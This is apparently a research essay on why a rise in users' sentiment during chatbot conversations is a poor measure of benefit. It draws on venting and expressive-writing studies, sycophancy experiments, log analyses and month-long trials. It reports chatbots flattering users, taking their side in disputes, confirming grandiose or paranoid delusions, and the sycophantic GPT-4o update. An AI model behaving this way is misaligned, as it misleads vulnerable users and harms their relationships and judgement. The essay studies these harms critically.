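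Venting has a reputation for curing anger in particular. Bushman tested this in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) by making 600 students angry. Each wrote an essay and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student. A third then hit a punching bag while thinking about that student and looking at a photograph said to be of them on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes.

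The students who thought about their critic were angriest afterward. On a scale from 15 to 75, their anger averaged 29.8, compared with 27.3 for those who thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who sat quietly. They also gave the critic louder and longer blasts of noise in a game than the students who sat quietly. Both effects were fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations. Thinking about the critic seems to have mattered more than the exercise, because the angriest group hit the bag fewer times on average than the fitness group.

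The students rated positive mood separately, and it did not differ among the three groups, so measuring positive mood alone would not have detected the harm.

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had almost no effect on average (a reduction of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09).

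These experiments concern punching and breathing, so they are only indirect evidence about typing to a chatbot. Bushman cites a more relevant experiment, in which students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly and then wrote for 20 minutes. Those who wrote about themselves and their emotions were angrier afterwards than those who wrote about neutral topics, such as the layout of the local post office. Users who tell a chatbot about someone who upset them are doing something similar.

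A sympathetic partner can encourage someone to keep going over a problem. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination, in which people do this together and validate each other's feelings while the feelings grow stronger. It looks like support but is associated with worse psychological outcomes. The association doesn't show that such talk causes the distress, since people with more troubles have more to talk about. It is unclear how often chatbots' replies follow this pattern, because the usual safety tests don't measure it.

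People who have not recovered from an upsetting event also keep wanting to talk about it. In eight studies that Zech and colleagues review, the more an event still upset people, the more they still talked about it. In most of these studies, feeling upset was linked even more strongly to feeling the need to talk than to actually talking. People hold back somewhat with friends, perhaps to avoid wearing out their patience. A chatbot is available every night, and users don't have to worry about tiring it. If a user keeps returning to the same quarrel, that may be a sign that she has not got over it.

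### Writing that hurts first

People can also recover without feeling relief. Pennebaker and Beall (1986) had people write about traumatic events in their lives rather than talk about them, so that a listener's reactions could not affect the result. In the many later experiments, people typically wrote about either a painful experience or a neutral topic for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four consecutive days.

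Writing about a painful experience often makes people feel worse straight afterwards, because recalling the event brings the emotion back. The benefits appear later. In the studies that Zech and colleagues review, people who had written about a trauma made fewer visits to the health centre for illness in the following weeks and reported fewer symptoms. In Pennebaker and Beall's experiment, writing about both the facts and the feelings affected health, while writing about the facts alone did not.

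Meta-analyses by Smyth in 1998 and Frattaroli in 2006 support the conclusion that expressive writing helps modestly. Its average effect on psychological outcomes is small to medium, and less consistent than its effect on physical health. It is unclear why writing helps. Zech and colleagues suggest that it may make people want to talk to others, whose support then helps them.

Suppose the woman spent twenty minutes writing to the chatbot about her father's birthday. She might begin with "I feel sick about it" and end with "I've treated her like this since we were children and I'm ashamed of it". A scorer might rate the first message negative (-0.5) and the second extremely negative (-1), a change of -0.5. Even if she were one of the people writing helps, the measure would count the session as a failure.

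These results don't mean that a fall in sentiment is a good sign. The experiments compare groups, and a group can feel worse after writing and be healthier a month later even if the people who felt worst didn't gain the most. Many conversations also make people miserable without helping them.

### Venting to a chatbot

Several recent experiments have tested venting to a chatbot, mostly by measuring how people feel as soon as they finish. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had students recall a frustrating experience with another person. According to a summary by Singapore Management University, the students then either talked about it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, or typed their thoughts into a Word document. Futurism reported that the students switched tasks a week later.

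Anger, fear and frustration were lower after the chatbot than after the document, but the two did not differ significantly in their effect on sadness or stress. This is evidence of short-term relief, since the students rated their own feelings and the researchers compared the chatbot with another activity. The experiment could not show whether a single chat left people better off a month later, because everybody switched activities after a week and had done both by then.

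Typing into a document is also an unusual comparison because it closely resembles expressive writing, which tends to lower mood at first and may help later. A chatbot can therefore leave people in a better mood than typing does in the first few minutes just by sparing them some of the discomfort, and nobody has shown that this advantage would last several weeks.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* compared talking to a chatbot with writing journal entries. The chatbot's advantage in happiness was largest for the most negative topics, which are probably the most unpleasant to write about alone. The researchers acknowledge that people may have responded to the novelty of talking to an AI.

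In *Emotional Support through AI*, Hu (2026) tested whether the benefits of venting depend on whether people believe they are talking to an AI or a human. This belief might be expected to matter, because Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people have different expectations of how much an AI and a human can feel. All 279 of Hu's participants vented to an AI, but Hu told only some of them so and let the others believe it was a human. In both groups, stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose, by comparable amounts.

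The experiment therefore suggests that believing the listener is human adds little to the relief. It can't show how much of the relief came from venting, because both groups vented.

In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people described an emotional experience and then talked to an empathetic chatbot or a human partner. The paper reports that the AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it. Nearly everyone in a company's logs has chosen to use the chatbot, so they may get more relief than an experiment with assigned conversations would suggest. The paper also reports that talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it, which measures of mood would not detect.

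*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, compared an hour with GPT-4, an hour with a chatbot set up as a supportive listener, and a waiting list. The researchers measured anxiety and depression with a questionnaire before the chat and again a week after it. With about 20 women in each chat group, the trial was likely to detect only a large effect. But adding a follow-up questionnaire and a waiting list to an experiment like Hu's would begin to show whether relief lasts.

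### What relief is worth

Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that this standard is too high. Someone who is frightened at three in the morning may not need to recover that night. If a conversation makes her less frightened for two hours and she falls asleep, it has done her good, even if the problem is still there when she wakes up. Painkillers are useful in the same way, though they don't mend a broken bone.

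Relief may be the right aim at first. Nils and Rimé point out that just after an event, people are seldom open to a new view of it and mostly want comfort. They suggest that comfort may suit this early period, with rethinking to follow when the person is ready. A user who feels less lonely after a conversation has gained something, and on a night when she might have harmed herself, a few calmer hours could matter more than any effect measured by questionnaire a month later.

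This is a good argument for valuing relief, but sentiment change is still a poor measure of benefit, because the last few messages don't reliably show how the person feels. It also matters what the relief replaces. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, comfort briefly brought people closer to a friend, partner or sibling. If the woman tells the chatbot about the quarrel and so never mentions it to her best friend, she may sleep just as well but miss a chance to grow closer to someone who can visit her. And if she needs the same relief every night for months, the chatbot should probably be helping her look for something that lasts longer.

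### Four combinations

A user can sound better or worse at the end of a conversation, and can benefit later or not. The experiments include an example of each of the four combinations, but none of them scored sentiment change. In the rows below, whether people would have sounded better or worse is only a guess, based on how they felt compared with a control group or on whether they said the session had helped.

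| | Later benefit | No later benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment probably up | A listener prompts rethinking: people are less upset straight away and two days later (Nils and Rimé) | People describe their feelings to an interviewer: they call the session relieving, but the event upsets them as much as it does the controls (Zech and Rimé) |
| Sentiment probably down | People write about a trauma: they often feel worse at first, but later make fewer visits to the health centre (studies reviewed by Zech and colleagues) | A listener offers comfort: people are more upset straight away and no better off two days later (Nils and Rimé) |

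The comforted people in the last cell could easily end up in the row above, because they felt close to their listener and might well have finished a chat with warm thanks.

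## Experiments and log studies on sycophantic validation

In Nils and Rimé's experiment, a listener could offer comfort or prompt the viewer to rethink the film. A chatbot can also tell the user that she was right. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. Most people enjoy agreement, so a user who gets it will probably sound happier, but she may also leave more certain of a view that will harm her.

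Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister opens with the same three messages as before, which score -0.5. This time the chatbot tells her that her sister is oversensitive and ought to apologise first. She ends with "Exactly!", "I knew it wasn't just me" and "Thank you, I feel SO much better". A scorer could fairly call that block extremely positive:

sentiment change = (+1.0) - (-0.5) = +1.5

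The chat that produced a letter of apology scored only +1.0. Goodbyes and low starting points raise the score for reasons unrelated to benefit or harm. Here the harmful reply itself raises the score, so a company that chose between the two conversations by score would choose the worse one.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts of three kinds and counted how often the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

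- General requests for advice: human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often.
- Reddit posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and readers agreed that they had: the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- Statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document: the models endorsed 47%.

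The Decoder describes a case in which a Reddit poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Overall, the paper reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47) average about 49. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

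These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. For general advice, that left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. The models still endorsed more than people did when the researchers counted the excluded replies in various ways. For the Reddit figure, the researchers picked only posts that readers had condemned and made each model choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have favoured the poster half the time. The 51% therefore shows that the models judged these disputes badly, but not necessarily that they favoured the user.

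In April 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 37,657 real conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their personal lives. A classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The percentages are not comparable with Cheng and colleagues' higher endorsement rates, because the classifier was a Claude model and assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree and gave praise in proportion to merit.

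Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Giving in to objections could by itself produce a rise in sentiment. If Claude first suggests that the woman should apologise, she might write "You're not listening, SHE started it" in her third message and "Thank you, that's what I needed to hear" in her last. The opening score would include her annoyance at an honest answer, so sentiment would rise when Claude pleased her by withdrawing that answer.

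Users who mention their feelings may get even more agreement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models were more sycophantic when they received information about a user's emotional state before the post they had to respond to. The states included loneliness and distress, which are common in affective conversations.

### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined that they were the poster in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either defended or faulted them. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales.

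| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three items: apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who received the unsympathetic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one.

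People therefore gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to reconcile. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more than the other chatbot's. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People described the other chatbot in such terms about equally often, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

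The design probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy because the comparison chatbot was so harsh. The researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap in people's conviction came from approval raising it and how much from disapproval lowering it. The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves.

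Sycophancy may have similar effects on political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They conclude that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, fail to recognise the sycophancy, and may become more extreme and overconfident as a result. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that people enjoyed the chats because of the validation, and that the preprint had not yet been peer-reviewed.

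### Three weeks with a neutral comparison

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included the neutral version that the earlier experiments lacked and asked people how they felt. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. A second model removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be doing something unwise, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

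People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral or challenging one. But its effect on their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other two, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The researchers had planned this last comparison as exploratory. People with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends and family did.

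Someone judging the chatbots by users' mood straight after a chat would therefore have picked the sycophantic one, although it left people no happier and perhaps a little less content with their friends.

The study also did not find several expected harms. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, though they were more certain than users of the challenging one. They did not become less intellectually humble, and they did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person. The self-rating result is hard to reconcile with the self-inflation in PsyPost's headline. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

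This result suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot, which may have talked people out of some of their conviction. It is not a direct replication of their work, because blaming somebody else is different from feeling in the right oneself. If the disapproving chatbot did weaken people's conviction, the main harm of sycophancy may be that a mistaken user misses an objection that could have changed her mind. That harm would be especially hard to find in a log, because the user leaves in a better mood with her opinion unchanged.

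### From pleasure to words

None of the papers on these experiments reports a sentiment score for users' messages. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about mood, and Rathje and colleagues asked about enjoyment. The main text of Cheng and colleagues' paper reports neither mood nor sentiment. So there is direct evidence that sycophantic replies please people, but we can only infer that they also make the sentiment of users' messages rise more during a conversation.

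It is plausible to infer from a rise in users' expressed sentiment that the conversation did them good. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, people whose messages sounded more positive were somewhat happier afterwards, and users' tone tended to follow the chatbot's. Satisfied users also have more reason to say thank you. But validation could lower the sentiment score in some conversations. If a woman complains about her sister and the chatbot agrees that the sister is selfish, the woman may reply "You're right, she's ALWAYS done this to me, I'm furious", which scores as negative. The effect of validation on the average score depends on how often it leads to relief and how often to more anger.

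The transcripts needed to settle this already exist. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment produced 800 chats, with users randomly assigned to an approving or disapproving chatbot. Scoring the sentiment of each user's first and last messages would show whether it rises more when the chatbot approves. Researchers could use Ibrahim and colleagues' transcripts to compare approving and neutral chatbots in the same way, and to check the sentiment scores against mood ratings from the same sessions.

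Until somebody does this, a rough calculation has to serve. Suppose that 25% of conversations are sycophantic, as in Anthropic's relationship conversations, and that the agreement lifts the closing block by one label in half of them:

rise in the average = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

The half is a guess. But a rise of that size would be enough to matter in an average that Anthropic described as slight.

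Reducing sycophancy would then lower the score, and a company that tracked only sentiment would record the improvement as a decline. Anthropic trained its later models on artificial relationship dilemmas and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. If the rate in ordinary use also halved, the average rise in this example would drop by 0.03.

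### High ratings for risky conversations

Anthropic's logs contain more direct evidence that users can like conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. A model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and judged the risk of distorted beliefs to be severe in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. This risk came most often from sycophantic validation of something the user already believed, and seldom from chatbots making things up.

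The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk were rated thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline for all three kinds of distortion.

This evidence is limited because few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The model also rated the potential for harm, not actual harm, and some users may have good reasons for wanting a chatbot to decide things for them. Still, risky conversations received better ratings than the rest. If users' approval were a reliable sign of benefit, those conversations should have received worse ratings.

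The researchers' summaries of the conversations suggest that expressed sentiment would be misleading in the same way. Some users had apparently come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

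Other users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and then regretted it. When users accepted such a message, they typically replied "perfect" or "I'll send this". Some later returned to the same conversation and wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me", but if a user regretted sending the message and never returned, the log would show only their initial approval.

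### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, partly because users had responded well to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

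OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. In such tests, the company compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

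Comparing two versions in the same week removes many distortions, but it could not correct for ratings that favoured agreement. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI does not mention scoring users' sentiment in these tests, so it is uncertain whether the score would have risen. But it probably would not have revealed the problem, since users who like a model enough to give it a thumbs-up are unlikely to sound unhappy with it. The people who noticed the problem had read the chatbot's replies and judged its behaviour.

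### When high spirits are a warning

Sometimes a rise in positive feeling is itself dangerous. An unusually elated or irritable mood is a defining symptom of mania, in which people may feel that they have special powers or a great mission, and may spend their savings or stop sleeping. Judged by sentiment scores, a conversation with such a person may look like a great success. Suppose a man opens with "Strange things keep happening at work and it's worrying me" and ends with "It all makes sense now, I was CHOSEN for this!!!" His score rises from -0.5 to +1, the same increase of 1.5 as the woman's when the chatbot blames her sister.

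Sharma and colleagues found conversations in Claude's logs in which users claimed to be prophets or gods, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL", and the users then made larger claims. In most groups of conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. In the model, this loop can trap even an ideally rational person, who adjusts her beliefs exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

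Some invented numbers show how fast confidence can grow if a user overestimates the chatbot's independence. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her idea is right, which is odds of 1 to 9. She also believes that the chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so each time it agrees, she multiplies her odds by four. After three separate agreements:

odds = (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or a probability of about 88%

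If the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is no evidence at all, and she should still be at 10%.

In another group of delusional conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, coworkers or intelligence services were following them. These users probably sounded more frightened, rather than more cheerful, as their suspicions grew. Checking for a fall in sentiment might catch some of these cases, but it would miss the users who believed they were prophets.

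Both groups are too small to show up in average sentiment. To find elated users, a company would have to look at the largest rises one by one and at what the users were happy about. A company that treats every large rise as good news has no reason to do this. Many of these rises would be harmless, such as when someone gets good exam results during a chat. None of the studies measured elation, so it is unclear what share of the largest rises should cause concern.

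### Warmth that helps and agreement that harms

Defenders of warm chatbots can fairly reply that the user is often right, or needs kindness more than criticism. A man whose father has died of an undetected illness may blame himself for not noticing it. A chatbot that tells him he could not have known is validating him, but this isn't sycophantic if it's true. If a developer's worry about sycophancy led its chatbot to argue with him, the product would be worse.

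*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found positive feelings about it in roughly 10% of them. One user credited the validation with improving her mental health. Some compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychologist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. But Rogers meant acceptance of the person, and a therapist can accept a client without agreeing with everything she says. Other users complained that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because it praised everything.

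In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the chatbot's reply separately from its verdict. The verdict had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, but a friendly, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. So a chatbot should be able to deliver an unwelcome opinion kindly. Training one to do this may be harder. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work by three of their team, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

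The user's closing words cannot show which kind of validation she received. The grieving son and the woman who now expects her sister to apologise could both write "Thank you, I feel so much better." Their messages would get the same sentiment score, and they might both give the same mood rating.

The chatbot's replies are more informative. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's questionnaire ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but only 0.46 for excitement. Excitement is probably the easiest of the three for a sentiment classifier to detect, so even a classifier that scored the chatbot's tone would miss most of the difference.

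Judging the replies also has a limit, because the transcript contains only the user's account. A grader can tell that the chatbot blamed the sister without knowing her side, but not whether the chatbot happened to be right that she is oversensitive. Anthropic's classifier can therefore detect when a chatbot agrees without enough evidence more reliably than when it agrees with something false.

A company could still combine the two measures by labeling each affective conversation as sycophantic or not, based on the chatbot's replies, and comparing sentiment change in the two groups. If sentiment rose more in the sycophantic conversations, even among users who opened in the same tone and brought similar problems, part of the overall rise would probably be due to flattery.

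## Mood after a conversation and wellbeing weeks later

Even if the chatbot did make the woman who quarrelled with her sister feel better by the time she logged off, she may be no better off a month later. To find out whether such improvements last, researchers need to measure the same people's mood around each conversation and their wellbeing weeks afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both in their three-week trial, where the sycophantic chatbot left people in a better mood after a chat but with no better emotional wellbeing. In *GenAI-DBT*, the coaching chatbot's users also did no better on the questionnaires after 30 days. A much larger British experiment followed people for four weeks.

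### A month of weekday conversations

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 3,534 adults to match the UK population in age, gender and race. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it once and filled in questionnaires again about a month later.

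The researchers varied how much the model behaved as if it wanted to befriend people. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and confided more over time. The relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. The researchers made these versions by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in one direction. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number. In tests, users who asked the model to change its manner had little success.

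The study randomly assigned each person to one of the versions, and either to talk about emotional matters, such as health and relationships, or to debate UK policy. The 997 people in the emotional group rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. The policy group rated their opinions instead, so the mood results cover only about half of the participants.

Everyone filled in validated questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions with people who used relationship-avoiding ones.

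| | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation, allowing for mood before it (points out of 100) | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 | -0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | +0.04 | -0.02 to 0.10 |

The friendlier models did put people in a slightly better mood, and because of the random assignment we can credit the models with it. But after a month of this, people's emotional health was the same as with the colder models. In a small trial, a result like that would mean little. Here the confidence interval leaves room for a difference of only a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. (It covers both topic groups, so a benefit twice that size could be hiding among the people who had emotional conversations, if the policy group got none.)

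The mood advantage also seems to have shrunk. Mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 with the others, though chance could explain the smaller decline. If both declines were steady, the advantage fell from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

It isn't surprising that a lift this small left no trace on the questionnaires. Suppose it lasted an hour after each weekday conversation, and that people are awake for 16 hours a day. Averaged over the whole week, their mood would be higher by:

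2.53 × (1/16) × (5/7) = 0.11 points out of 100

Kirk and colleagues did not measure how long the lift in mood lasted, so the hour is a guess. But a questionnaire about the past two weeks would probably not detect the lift unless it lasted most of the day or changed something else in a person's life.

Part of the lift may have come from flattery. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model on standard benchmarks, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 88.6% at the most relationship-seeking one. (Both settings were more extreme than any in the trial itself.)

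Comparing friendly and cold models doesn't show whether talking to either is better than not talking to a chatbot at all. People who had only one conversation provide some evidence on this. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional topics every weekday (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.04 to 0.07). The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but they drew both groups from the same pool and adjusted for their starting scores.

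After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11), the opposite of what most people would expect. The policy group also did better than people who had talked to the model once. The paper gives that difference as 0.09 (0.08 to 0.25). Those figures can't all be right, because the estimate should lie near the middle of its interval. The authors suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful.

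These results may not apply to every user. The researchers paid people from the general population to talk to a model that wasn't designed for therapy. One of the venting studies reported that emotional support from an AI works better for people who have chosen it. If so, a trial that assigns the topic may understate the benefit. The published results also compare groups, so they don't show whether the people whose mood rose most in each conversation ended the month in better health. A formal test of mood as a proxy would need to examine that.

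### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After every conversation, participants also rated how engaging they found the model. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher out of 100 than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

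A developer who compared the two after a single conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the friendly one. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on this kind of short-term preference.

People grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Once a week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over for the week. The ratings were 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. They rose in every group by about 2 points a week on average, with most of the increase in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

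Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. As the authors note, the excitement of a human relationship also wears off while attachment deepens, but a good relationship brings benefits. In this trial, people became more attached without any measurable gain in health.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra. The 44% who said goodbye had been much sadder that the conversations were ending than those who just left (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high among people who had talked to the model for a month as among those who had talked to it once.

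This adds another explanation for warm endings in chat logs. Users may say fond goodbyes because they have become attached to the chatbot. If attachment grows with use, regular users' closing messages could get warmer over the months while their health stays the same. This was a permanent farewell, though, and people may end everyday chats differently.

For 23.0% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while liking for the model fell, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. They classified people only by the direction of the two trends, so someone whose ratings barely moved could fall into this group. The pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model than among those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. For every 11 people given the first combination instead of the second, one more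 person showed the pattern.

### A rise in every session and a falling baseline

Mood can improve in every single conversation while the person gets steadily worse. Take the man who comes back to a chatbot every night a little more desperate than the night before. Suppose that on a scale from -1 to +1, each session lifts his mood by 0.2, but each begins 0.05 lower than the last:

| Session | Mood at start | Mood at end | Change |
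|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 5 | -0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 10 | -0.45 | -0.25 | +0.20 |
| 20 | -0.95 | -0.75 | +0.20 |

By the fifth session, he logs off feeling no better than he did when he first logged on. By the twentieth, he is close to the bottom of the scale, yet the average change is still +0.20. Between one session and the next he loses 0.25, which is everything the session gave him and a little more. Over the whole period:

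total change = (20 × 0.20) - (19 × 0.25) = 4.00 - 4.75 = -0.75

The measure includes all of the 4.00 and none of the 4.75 because it covers only changes during conversations. Even if his words matched his mood perfectly, an analyst would find the same encouraging rise in every one of his sessions.

When conversations are scored by how much a user's expressed sentiment rises, a user who is recovering can score lower than one who isn't. If his sentiment starts each conversation 0.05 higher than it started the last one but doesn't change during the conversation, he scores zero every time, even though his life is improving.

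If the company links each user's conversations over time, it can tell these two men apart by their opening scores. But the scores don't show what caused the first man's decline. His marriage may be ending, and the nightly chat may be the only thing slowing the decline. Or he may be talking to the chatbot instead of to a friend who would have helped him more. The log would look the same in both cases, so only a comparison with similar people who don't use the chatbot could show which is true.

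### Two weeks with role-play companions

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected data that would show such a decline if there were one. The study used ecological momentary assessment, in which people repeatedly give brief reports of how they feel during daily life. Its 102 participants were adults in Australia who already used role-play companions, chatbots that stay in character as a film hero, a mentor or a boyfriend.

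For seven days, participants chatted with a character of their choice on a website the researchers had built. Each day they picked an emoji for their mood when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They then stopped chatting for a week. They filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after the week of chatting and after the week off.

The researchers used a clustering program to sort participants into four groups by how depressed, lonely and socially anxious they were at the start. These are the results:

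| Group | People | Mood within the day | Depression during the week of use | Depression during the week without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | rose (p < .001) | no clear change | no clear change |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | rose slightly (p = .165) | no clear change | no clear change |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | rose (p < .001) | fell (p = .008) | rose (reported p = .040) |
| High on all three | 23 | rose (p = .003) | fell (p = .037) | no clear change |

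Mood rose within the day in all four groups, though the rise in the mainly anxious group could be due to chance. The paper concludes that companions can bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration. The most striking support for this is that depression scores in the mildly distressed group went back up once people stopped using the companions.

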